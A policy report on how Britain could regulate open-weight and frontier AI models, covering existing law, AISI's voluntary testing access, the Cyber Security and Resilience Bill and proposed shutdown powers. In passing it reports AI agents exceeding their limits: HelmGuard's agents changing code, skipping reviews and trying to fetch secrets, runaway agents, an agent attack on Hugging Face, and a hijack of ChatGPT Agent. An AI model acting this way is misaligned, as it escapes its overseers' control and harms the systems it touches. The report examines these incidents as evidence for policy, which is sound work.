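Nobody has a good estimate of what open-weight frontier models are worth to the economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies and relied on figures for related activities. A European Commission study estimated that open science added €65–95 billion a year to the EU's GDP. An econometric study projected that open-source software would contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than a year earlier.

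The first two figures are about different things, and the third is a count of projects, which doesn't show whether anybody found them useful. Open-source software is usually cheap to run, whereas a large open-weight model needs expensive hardware. Many users of open weights could also buy a similar service from a closed developer. The benefit of a release, like its marginal risk, depends on what people could do without it. It may be only the difference in price for a firm that could switch to a hosted model, but it could be the whole value of using AI for a firm that cannot let its data leave its premises.

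The direct evidence consists mostly of prices and individual cases, many of them from companies describing their own products. It shows that the benefits exist but not how large they are nationally. Ministers therefore have to weigh a risk against a benefit when nobody has measured either well, and they shouldn't treat GDP figures for open-source software as a measure of that benefit.

### Which benefits would survive a delay?

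NTIA warned that restrictions could slow safety research and drive talent and investment abroad, but thought that targeted restrictions might do less harm than broad ones. Some of the best evidence for this comes from supporters of open release. Microsoft and its co-signatories want organisations to keep frontier-scale models for "genuine frontier problems" and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else. Giacomelli (2026) argues in *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* that Britain needs operational control of the AI behind its public services, but that many public tasks do not need a frontier model.

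Suppose a rule delayed the publication of only the most capable general-purpose models by six months and left all existing weights available.

| Use of open weights | Likely cost of the delay |
|---|---|
| Summarising confidential records, routine coding | Small, since existing models can do the work |
| Adapting a model to Welsh or to a profession | Small, though the result would improve later |
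| Specialised scientific models | None, if the rule covered only general-purpose models |
| Developing interpretability methods | Small for methods that work on modest models |
| Studying the newest models' behaviour | Large, unless developers gave researchers access |
| Finding flaws in software | Possibly large for defenders without access to a closed model |
| Fallback if a foreign supplier cuts Britain off | Moderate, because the fallback would be older |
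| Competing with the best closed models | Large for a developer whose business depends on publishing early |

A rule for general-purpose frontier models could delay the model Madhavapeddy needs to check Docker for flaws. It wouldn't affect Tessera, an open model he also works on, which turns satellite images into a description of every ten-metre patch of land on Earth. His colleagues are using Tessera to find the brambles and hedgerows where hedgehogs live.

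How much delaying open release would harm defenders depends on what attackers could use in the meantime. If the delay kept a new hacking ability from both sides, defenders would lose little, and getting early access could put them ahead. If criminals were already getting the same ability from a stolen account or a closed model on general sale, defenders would be worse off.

The delay would also weaken the fallback. If it applied everywhere, the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in hacking ability would grow to 10 to 13 months. Most offices would barely notice, but a security team that lost its American supplier would be using tools about a year out of date.

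These estimates assume that the delay ends. Six months may be enough for software companies to repair the flaws that a new model can find, but it would do little to reduce the danger from a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A government might therefore have to hold back such a model for years, and researchers and British users would lose its benefits during that time.

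## What can ministers already do under existing law and voluntary agreements?

Ministers cannot order a developer to hand over a frontier model for testing, and they have no general power to block a model's release on the grounds that it is dangerous. Existing laws cover parts of the problem, such as the use of personal data in training or the supply of hacking tools. Export controls are the closest thing ministers have to a power over model weights, but they generally exempt anything published for everyone to download. AISI can test models before release only if developers consent, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of the most important developers not to consent.

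### Data protection

Anyone who trains a model on personal data must comply with the UK GDPR, the data protection law that Britain kept after leaving the European Union. The law can also apply to foreign developers that offer services to people in Britain. Developers need a lawful basis for using the data and must assess the risks before any processing that seriously threatens people's rights. The Information Commissioner's Office can demand information, order a company to stop using data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

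This law applies during training, which is unusual for a British law. In June 2024 Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its main models, paused a plan to train AI on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the Commissioner's office raised concerns. It resumed the plan that September after making it easier for users to object.

But the regulator can act only on the handling of personal data. A developer could train an expert hacking model on computer code without breaking data protection law. The law covers published weights only if they contain personal data, for example if the model can recite details about a real person. Even then, an order to delete the weights would not affect somebody running a copy at home for purely personal purposes, because the law exempts such use.

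Data protection law may do more to prepare organisations targeted by AI-assisted attacks, since they must take appropriate measures to protect the personal data they hold. The Information Commissioner's Office published five steps for doing so in May 2026, including faster repairs and tighter control over suppliers' access, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook*.

### The Online Safety Act

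The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, applies to services that let users share content with each other or search the internet. That covers some chatbots but not those that answer only from their own model and have no sharing features, as two ministers acknowledged in March 2026 (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

Parliament has since given ministers a way to close that gap. A new section 216A lets them use regulations to extend the Act to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to 10% of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament.

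Regulations under existing law are probably the quickest way to impose duties on companies that run frontier models for the public, because they do not need another Act. However, they can cover only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for "priority offences". As enacted in 2023, the list of those offences included terrorism and fraud but not computer misuse. Ministers could therefore require a company to guard against its chatbot helping a terrorist build a weapon, but would find it harder to act if the chatbot helped a vandal break into a hospital's network.

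The Act also regulates services, and a file of weights on someone's own computer is not a service. A repository such as Hugging Face may count as one because its users upload files for others. It would then have to deal with illegal files, but publishing an ordinary model's weights is not illegal, so this duty would not require it to remove them.

### Hacking tools and image generators

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 mainly targets people who break into computers, but section 3A also makes it an offence to supply an "article" intending that somebody will use it for hacking, or believing that somebody is likely to. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, which seems broad enough to include model weights.

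A developer probably could not commit this offence just by publishing a capable general-purpose model. The developer would know that some people might misuse the model, but security companies know the same about the hacking tools they supply. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, prosecutors should therefore consider whether the article has widespread legitimate uses, as general-purpose models do. They should also consider whether the supplier gave it only to vetted security professionals or posted it openly, which would count against open release. No prosecutor seems to have charged the developer of such a model with this offence.

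The Act is even less suited to AI agents that break into systems unprompted. Unauthorised access is a crime only if a person intended it and knew it was unauthorised. If a company's agent attacked someone else's system because of a badly configured test, the company could often truthfully deny both intent and knowledge.

Parliament has written much stricter rules for models that produce sexual images of children. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This includes programs and electronic information, so the offence can cover model weights, including copies already on private computers. A company that stores users' files is exempt if it didn't know what a file was and removed it promptly on finding out. The offence was not yet in force in late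 August, according to the official online text of the Act.

The offence is aimed at people who fine-tune ordinary models on abuse images and sometimes sell the results. In its factsheet on the Act, the government describes a web page with links to models that could imitate 128 named victims, and promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A general image model is not made to produce abuse images, even if somebody could misuse it.

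A related offence in section 99 of the Act came into force on 29 June 2026. It covers making or supplying a tool that generates fake intimate images, if a reasonable person would think the accused made or supplied it for that use. The accused can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people making such images of someone without consent. It is unclear what those steps would be for someone who publishes weights, since users can remove most safeguards.

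These offences show that Parliament can prohibit a particular type of model, make hosting companies act once they know they host one, and punish people for keeping a copy. But they are a poor template for frontier models. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to own a generator of child abuse images, so the law can list the exceptions, such as the police and approved testers. Many people have good reasons to own a model that finds security flaws, and a ban on possession would criminalise those who use one to repair software.

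### Investment screening and product safety

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a deal that threatens national security or attach conditions to it. The Act covers taking control of a company and acquiring assets, including software and algorithms. In 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It could probably also stop a British developer from licensing its model weights to a buyer that ministers distrusted. *AI and Intellectual Property*, by the barristers' chambers 3PB, notes that such screening can suspend the commercial use of intellectual property without changing who owns it.

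A developer that trains and launches its own model has made no such deal. Publishing the weights gives each downloader a right to use them, so a lawyer might argue that each download is an acquisition. But the Act lets ministers examine one transaction at a time, which they cannot do for thousands of anonymous downloads.

Product safety law includes a power to order recalls, but it mainly covers physical goods. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new safety rules for products, including the software inside them, but it defines a product as a tangible item. If a toymaker put an open-weight model in a talking doll, the toymaker would have to make sure the doll was safe. The model's developer would probably have no duty under this law, whether the model was built into a doll or downloaded on its own.

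### Export control and the public domain

British exporters need a licence to send abroad anything on the government's lists of military and "dual-use" items (civilian items with military uses). The lists include software and technology, and sending a file electronically counts as exporting it. The University of Cambridge's *Publications and export controls* explains that whether a transfer is an export depends on where the exporter and recipient are, not where the server is. A researcher in London may therefore need a licence to share controlled files with a colleague in California, even if the files stay in a British data centre.

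The lists do not appear to control the weights of general-purpose models as such. The Export Control Order 2008 defines technology as "specific information" necessary for developing, producing or using goods or software. According to 3PB, a model counts only if it contains or conveys the technical information needed for a controlled item, and it is still debatable whether weights are specific information. A model built to design missile parts would be a stronger candidate for control than a chatbot that can answer some questions about missiles.

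Controlled technology and software are generally exempt from export controls once they are "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further sharing. HEECA (2022), the association for university export control staff, advises that researchers may put controlled software on an open-source platform for anyone to download, but may not use publication to get it to a particular overseas collaborator without a licence.

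The exemption protects ordinary science, but it would have a perverse effect if model weights were on the control list. A developer that used staged release and vetted each overseas user would face more controls than one that published immediately. HEECA warns that sharing controlled technology before publication can require a licence, so a British developer might need one to send its weights to an American company for safety testing. It could then publish the same weights worldwide without a licence.

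Stricter rules apply to weapons of mass destruction. Exporters must not send even unlisted items abroad if they suspect, or the government has told them, that somebody might use the items in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (the government's guidance on export controls for dual-use items). Ministers could try to stop a British developer from publishing a dangerous biological model by warning it that somebody might use the model in this way. Making the model public might not fully exempt the developer, because the government's *Export controls applying to academic research* lists not being in the public domain as only one of several factors that can make a licence necessary. But the rules usually depend on what the exporter knows about a recipient, and a developer publishing a model's weights does not know who will download them.

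Ministers could narrow the general exemption without a new Act. Under section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, export orders may restrict making information generally available to the public only if the restriction is necessary and goes no further than necessary. An order covering a model that had been shown to help people make a pathogen might pass that test, but one covering every large open-weight model would be much harder to justify. A company might avoid British controls by publishing from an overseas office, since the government's *Export of technology* guidance generally exempts transfers that British people make while abroad, except those related to weapons of mass destruction.

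In January 2025, the Biden administration in the United States introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with exceptions for many companies from allied countries. The rule exempted published weights because officials thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since foreigners could already download something better. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

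The Trump administration later used export controls more aggressively, making Anthropic suspend access to its newest closed models in June 2026 (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*). Britain could write similar rules, but it has far fewer developers to apply them to.

### What AISI can do

AISI gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. It also tests models after release and had tested more than 30 in total by October 2025, Narayan told Parliament (Parallel Parliament).

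AISI measures what a model can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and tries to defeat the model's safeguards. Some of this work requires more access than customers get. For example, AISI used versions without safeguards in the Zero Energy tests.

Developers benefit because the testers find faults for them to fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. The testers combined these flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, and could break through its protections about half the time. An attacker could then have impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI also says its work with the two institutes helped strengthen safeguards against biological misuse. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens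 of vulnerabilities through tests before deployment.

When AISI gets a worrying result, it can ask the developer to fix the problem, brief ministers and publish its findings. It can also help other agencies warn potential victims. When AISI published the Zero Energy results in December, the NCSC issued a companion post telling British organisations to reassess the risk, according to Help Net Security.

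AISI cannot block a launch because no law makes release depend on its findings. It also has no power to require developers to provide a model for testing, and it has not publicly asked for that power. It wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have told MPs that they would act on a serious warning about a model they control, but they would decide for themselves whether the evidence was strong enough.

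Parliament also finds it hard to check how well the agreements are working. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on which models were being tested (Parallel Parliament). There can be good security reasons for withholding this information, but MPs may not learn that a company has refused access unless somebody leaks it.

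### How AISI lost access in September 2026

Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos Preview in the spring. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test the model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had also received Fable before its release (Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate).

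Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. It had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had not made the model available to any organisation outside the United States. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AISI*).

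Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That is a reasonable precaution if a model might find flaws in government software, but it left AISI waiting for another government to finish its own work.

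The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Google had announced Argon about two weeks earlier, released it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, and given the US government early access (Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Narayan did not name the other models, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

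The interruption was brief, and ministers never confirmed that it went beyond one model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, had already argued after the Mythos 5.1 launch that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). A legal duty would help if a company were reluctant, but it would be less useful if the White House told an American company not to comply.

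Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" because it relied on someone else's technology (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### Early access to open-weight models

There seems to be no public confirmation that any company has let AISI test an open-weight model before release, when a bad result would be most useful. OpenAI and Google both have agreements with AISI and publish some open-weight models, so such testing may have happened privately.

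No Chinese developer appears to have given AISI early access. When Narayan praised Britain's access in August, he was referring only to the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit that Britain co-hosted in May 2024. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their models and to consider outside evaluations as appropriate, but not to give AISI access. Z.ai could have invited AISI to test GLM-5.3 during the two weeks in August 2026 when it held back the weights, but there is no sign that it did.

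The *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that AISI tests open-weight models anyway. AISI may sometimes be able to start before the weights are published, because a developer can launch a hosted version first. When CAISI reported its results for Kimi K3, it said the weights had yet to be published, which suggests that it and AISI tested the model before their release. Even a few days' warning could help defenders prepare. But AISI would be testing without the developer's help, and the developer would be free to publish the weights whatever AISI found.

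| Power | Whom it binds | Before release | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Organisations using personal data | Yes, but only over personal data | Only if they contain personal data |
| Online Safety Act | Sharing and search services, plus other AI services if ministers extend it | Very little | Only illegal files on services it covers |
| Computer Misuse Act | Hackers and suppliers of their tools | Only if the developer intends criminal use | Possibly, but untested |
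| Image-generator offences | Makers and suppliers; also possessors of child abuse image generators | Yes, for models made for that use | Yes for those models, no for ordinary ones |
| National Security and Investment Act | Parties to a sale or licence | Only if there is a deal to review | Not in practice |
| Product safety law | Makers and sellers of physical goods | Not for a model on its own | Only inside a product |
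| Export control | Mainly exporters in the UK | Yes, if the weights are controlled and going abroad | Generally exempt, with possible exceptions for weapons |
| AISI agreements | Nobody by law | Testing with the developer's consent | Testing without consent, but no recall |

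## What would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill add?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the government its first legal power aimed specifically at AI agents. Officials could use it to find out why an agent caused a cyber incident, and perhaps to make the agent's developer help them. Even on the broadest public reading, the power would not let ministers block a model's release or stop a developer publishing its weights.

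The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026, when ITPro still called it "upcoming". According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, ministers introduced it in November 2025, the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee examined it in early September. The government tabled its AI clause on 19 October, and the Lords added it to the bill. MPs debated the bill again in late November. Both Houses must agree on the same text before it can receive Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval.

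### Who the bill covers

Most of the bill has nothing to do with AI. It updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services, such as electricity networks, water companies and hospital trusts, to secure the computer systems they depend on. Twelve regulators enforce the rules in different sectors. The government's *Summary of the Bill* says that the rules cover power cuts, equipment failure and human error as well as hacking. An AI agent that shut down a control system by mistake could therefore cause an incident under these rules even without an attack.

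The bill extends the regulations to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. A data centre would generally be covered if its capacity was at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if it served only its owner's business.

The bill would still not cover many victims of cyber attacks. In *Cyber security*, Miller cites attacks that cost Marks & Spencer about £300 million in profit and closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month, but neither retail nor car manufacturing is an essential service under the bill. The bill also excludes government departments, although Burnham promised in November to review this.

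Under the bill as introduced, a regulator could also designate a company as a critical supplier, but only if it supplies goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relies on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must be capable of disrupting the organisation's service, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life in some part of the UK.

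The Bill sets no minimum size for designating a critical supplier. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), Narayan calls size an imperfect guide to risk and says this provision can catch smaller providers. An AI start-up with ten employees might qualify if a water company depended on it. But designation alone would achieve little. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, critical suppliers would have no baseline duties until ministers added them through regulations.

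Regulated organisations would have to give a first notice within 24 hours of discovering an incident and a full one within 72 hours, and tell the NCSC at the same time, according to *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The bill would also lower the reporting threshold to include incidents capable of harming an organisation's systems. In September the government broadened the test for reporting again, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

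Regulators could fine an organisation up to £17 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. For other breaches, the limit in the original bill was £10 million or 2%. The version UK Parliament published in November 2025 also lets regulators charge organisations for the cost of supervising them.

It is less clear how far these ordinary rules cover AI developers. They apply to certain digital services, including search engines and cloud computing. Two peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition. In their explanatory note, published by UK Parliament, they said they wanted to establish whether it already included generative models and agents. A hosted model might count as cloud computing, because customers are in effect renting the developer's computers, but downloaded weights that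 a customer runs on its own machines almost certainly would not.

### What the AI clause would do

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their products. The clause followed a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them happening again.

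Jack Miller of the company HelmGuard quotes the trigger as a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and writes that the government can gather information about incidents this causes. He adds that many people see the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as the reason the Lords acted. A similar attack on a British essential service would probably meet the test.

The quoted words seem to exclude ordinary misuse. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital and the agent does it, the criminal has not lost control of the agent. The hospital would still have to report the attack, but the AI clause probably wouldn't apply, even though misuse is the danger that published weights most clearly increase. Telecompaper's phrase "AI cyber security incidents" is wide enough to include such an attack, but it summarises the clause's purpose, while Miller quotes the clause itself. In November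 the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked what kind of incident the clause would cover, but according to Miller the minister gave no example and suggested he might need to reply by letter.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a much stronger power. Smith writes that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models. Politicians could impose sanctions on companies that refused.

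Both accounts may be largely right, since Miller is mainly describing when the power applies and Smith is describing what officials could do with it. An investigator who wants to know why an agent disabled a control system may need to see the developer's records and run the model again in the same conditions. If the clause allows that, ministers could compel the testing of a frontier model for the first time. But if Miller is right about when the power applies, they could do so only after an incident. Smith's description of a general power to regulate AI companies would then be too strong, because the power would not cover developers whose agents had caused no incident.

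Much of the bill's effect depends on rules that ministers have yet to write. Telecompaper reports that the government will follow the clause with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Developers will want to know what they must hand over, how quickly, and what penalty they would face for refusing. Peers were already uneasy about how much the bill left to ministers. Clement-Jones proposed removing a power to change by regulation what the government's reports on the regime must cover. According to UK Parliament, he was responding to a recommendation from the Lords committee that scrutinises such powers.

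Smith also complains that Parliament had too little time to examine the clause, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance. MPs did debate the bill in November, but the committees that examine bills line by line had finished in both Houses before the clause existed. That is a poor way to make a law when the minister could not readily give examples of what it meant.

She also worries that developers will launch their models later in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Delays can hurt defenders. In October, for example, someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. But the 7% figure predates the clause, and a duty to answer questions after an incident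 gives developers much less reason to delay a launch than a compulsory test before launch would.

Alongside the clause, ministers proposed limiting international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. British officials could therefore tell the US government what they had learned about a faulty agent, but the bill would not let them tell the Chinese government, even if a Chinese company had made the model.

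### Near misses

Miller thinks the clause is too weak. His company began monitoring its AI agents and found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and bringing in unapproved outside software. One agent tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where nobody would normally look. Because the attempt to fetch secrets caused no incident, Miller says, a company in the same position would report it voluntarily or not at all.

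He also objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". This is a doubtful reading of the clause, since a company that never watched its agent can still lose control of it. The objection is stronger in practice, because a company with no record of what its agent did may blame a hacker or a software fault, and officials would never learn that the clause applied.

The bill's ordinary reporting rules may cover some of what the clause doesn't. If an agent got into a control room's systems and left without breaking anything, the event was at least capable of causing harm. An attempt that the company's defences blocked immediately probably wouldn't need to be reported.

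The Conservative shadow minister Ben Spencer tried to deal with this in February. His amendment, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), would have required organisations to say in their incident reports whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to the sector, even if they had prevented the failure's effects. In October, ministers promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

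The case for compulsory reports is that near misses are far more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. But a rule that covered every blocked action would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, because agents often make harmless mistakes. Spencer's amendment avoided some of this problem by covering only new kinds of failure.

### An energy company and an open-weight model

Smith says that if an energy company uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers. On Smith's reading, this could apply to GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and its developer if an electricity network company downloaded the model, fine-tuned it, and used the resulting agent to reroute power around faults.

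The network company clearly has duties under the bill because it operates an essential service. It is less clear whether Z.ai, which published the model, has any. Z.ai has no contract with the network company and may not know it exists. A regulator would have to argue that putting a file online for anyone to download counts as supplying it "directly". The regulator would also have to show that an incident affecting Z.ai's own systems could interrupt the electricity supply, but the network company's copy would keep working even if every computer at Z.ai failed.

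Z.ai would therefore probably escape designation. A regulator could much more easily designate a British firm that adapted and maintained the agent, or OpenAI if the network company sent its requests to a model that OpenAI hosted. Smith's warning is more convincing for hosted models than for the open-weight one in her example. The AI clause might still apply to Z.ai if later regulations let officials question the developer of any agent involved in an incident, even if that developer was not a critical supplier.

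If the agent ignored an instruction, disconnected a substation and cut off a town, the company would have to tell its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours, and the loss of control would trigger the AI clause. Officials could then ask for the agent's instructions, its logs and details of the fine-tuning. The company holds most of this evidence, and its own changes may have caused the fault. Officials could also download the original weights and test them without asking Z.ai. They would need Z.ai mainly to explain how it trained the model and whether other users had reported the same problem, but Britain might not be able to make a company in China answer.

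The investigation might lead the network company to stop using the agent, and the NCSC could warn others, but the investigation would not correct anyone else's copy.

| Event at the energy company | Must the company report it? | Would the AI clause apply? | Who could correct the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted agent cuts off the supply | Yes | Probably | The developer, for all its customers |
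| The company's own copy of an open-weight agent does so | Yes | Probably | The company, for its own copy |
| An agent tries to, but the company's defences stop it | Only if it came close to causing serious harm | Probably not | The same people as above, if they notice |
| A criminal uses an open-weight agent to do so | Yes | Probably not | Only the criminal |

The bill would also do little about the company's dependence on a foreign model. In June, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a "Digital Sovereignty Strategy" on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

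### AISI's role

Whoever investigated the power cut would need to know how to test a frontier model, which energy and water regulators have had little reason to learn. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and Narayan has promised a specialist government capability for responding to major incidents involving agents. But the bill as it stands leaves AISI without statutory powers. The government did not accept an amendment on AISI's powers proposed by Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and Oxford engineering professor.

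A legal right to information would help AISI most when a developer had something to hide. After an accident, a company facing lawsuits may be much less willing to share its records than it was to share a new model before launch. But developers might also become more guarded before launch if AISI could later use what it learned against them. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the power to a regulator, which could ask AISI to do the technical work. AISI said in October that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, so ministers could refuse an amendment creating this right without overruling their own experts.

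### Emergency shutdown

In June, Alex Sobel proposed a more drastic power. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gives the text of his new clause. The clause would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" in "an AI security or operational emergency" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre used or deployed. Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords. The government accepted neither proposal.

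Sobel's clause would have let ministers use the power only in an emergency, and only after making regulations, which Parliament could have rejected. These safeguards mattered because the clause's broad definition of an AI system covered machines that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content or recommendations, which would include a spam filter. How widely ministers could use the power therefore depended almost entirely on what counted as an emergency and who decided that one had begun.

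The narrower half of the power might also have been hard to use. Data centres often rent computers to customers, who choose what to run on them, so a lawyer could dispute whether the data centre had "used or deployed" a customer's model. Ministers could avoid the argument by shutting down the whole building, but that might cut off a bank or hospital whose systems were also there.

The best argument for a switch is speed. AISI contained its runaway agents about an hour after discovering the problem, but it was running them itself and wanted them to stop. A company might hesitate to turn off a profitable service, or dispute that its agent was responsible. Ministers who had to find legal authority during the emergency could lose hours while the agent kept running.

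One reason to refuse the amendments is Mondaq's objection that a purely British switch could work only with international agreement. Another is that the bill already contains a narrower emergency power. Clause 43 lets ministers direct regulated organisations to take steps to protect national security, which could include isolating a high-risk system. Under the original bill, an organisation that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Since large data centres would be regulated, a minister might be able to make one disconnect a dangerous AI agent. But the power is meant for threats to the regulated organisation's own systems, so it may not cover a data centre that is working normally while a customer uses it to attack somebody else.

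Clause 43 has its own accountability problem, because ministers may want to keep a direction secret. Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise even a redacted direction, and the minister said yes. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister then wrote to MPs that laying copies before Parliament was the government's "default position". Spencer pointed out that this was not quite the same promise. A shutdown power would need a firmer promise, since a mistaken order could do serious damage within minutes.

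Ministers have not rejected every power of this kind. Howse reported in September that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Such a restriction could require a developer to suspend a hosted service for British users, without turning off a data centre.

### Copies that run elsewhere

Even a well-drafted switch would directly control only computers in Britain. If a gang attacked British hospitals with an open-weight model running on rented machines in Slough, ministers could order the data centre to turn those machines off, and the attack might stop. But the gang would still have the weights, or could download them again, so it could rent machines in another country and resume. If a smaller model were good enough, the gang might not need a data centre and could use a home computer instead. A home computer typically uses less than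 a kilowatt, under a thousandth of the capacity at which the bill starts to regulate data centres.

A closed model exists in far fewer places than an open one, but most of them are abroad. If ministers shut down the British machines running an American company's model, copies on servers in Virginia could still attack British networks. Persuading the developer would achieve more, because it can stop the model on every machine it controls. The power to shut down machines would work best on a model that existed only in Britain, such as an unreleased one that a developer was still training here.

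Using the switch could make matters worse if the attackers were running a model whose weights had been published. They could move their copies abroad, while the hospitals would lose any AI tools they were running in the same British data centres to defend themselves.

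## What duties could Parliament place on frontier developers?

Parliament could require frontier developers to publish what they know about their models' dangers, to let outsiders test the models, to prove that a model is safe enough before releasing it, or to stop building a model. The lighter duties would mainly keep the government informed and are fairly easy to draft. The European Union and California already have some. The heavier duties would let the government prevent a dangerous launch, but someone must first decide how much danger is too much, and no minister has done that.

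The fullest British proposal is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator. Nine of the ten gaps it lists concern developers' general duties, and the other concerns irreversible releases. The committee also wants a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for people affected by AI, criminal offences for misuse and an international convention, because it doubts that any one approach would be enough.

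### Who would set the limits

Developers told the business committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But the committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants ministers rather than companies to decide which risks society should accept, because ministers answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

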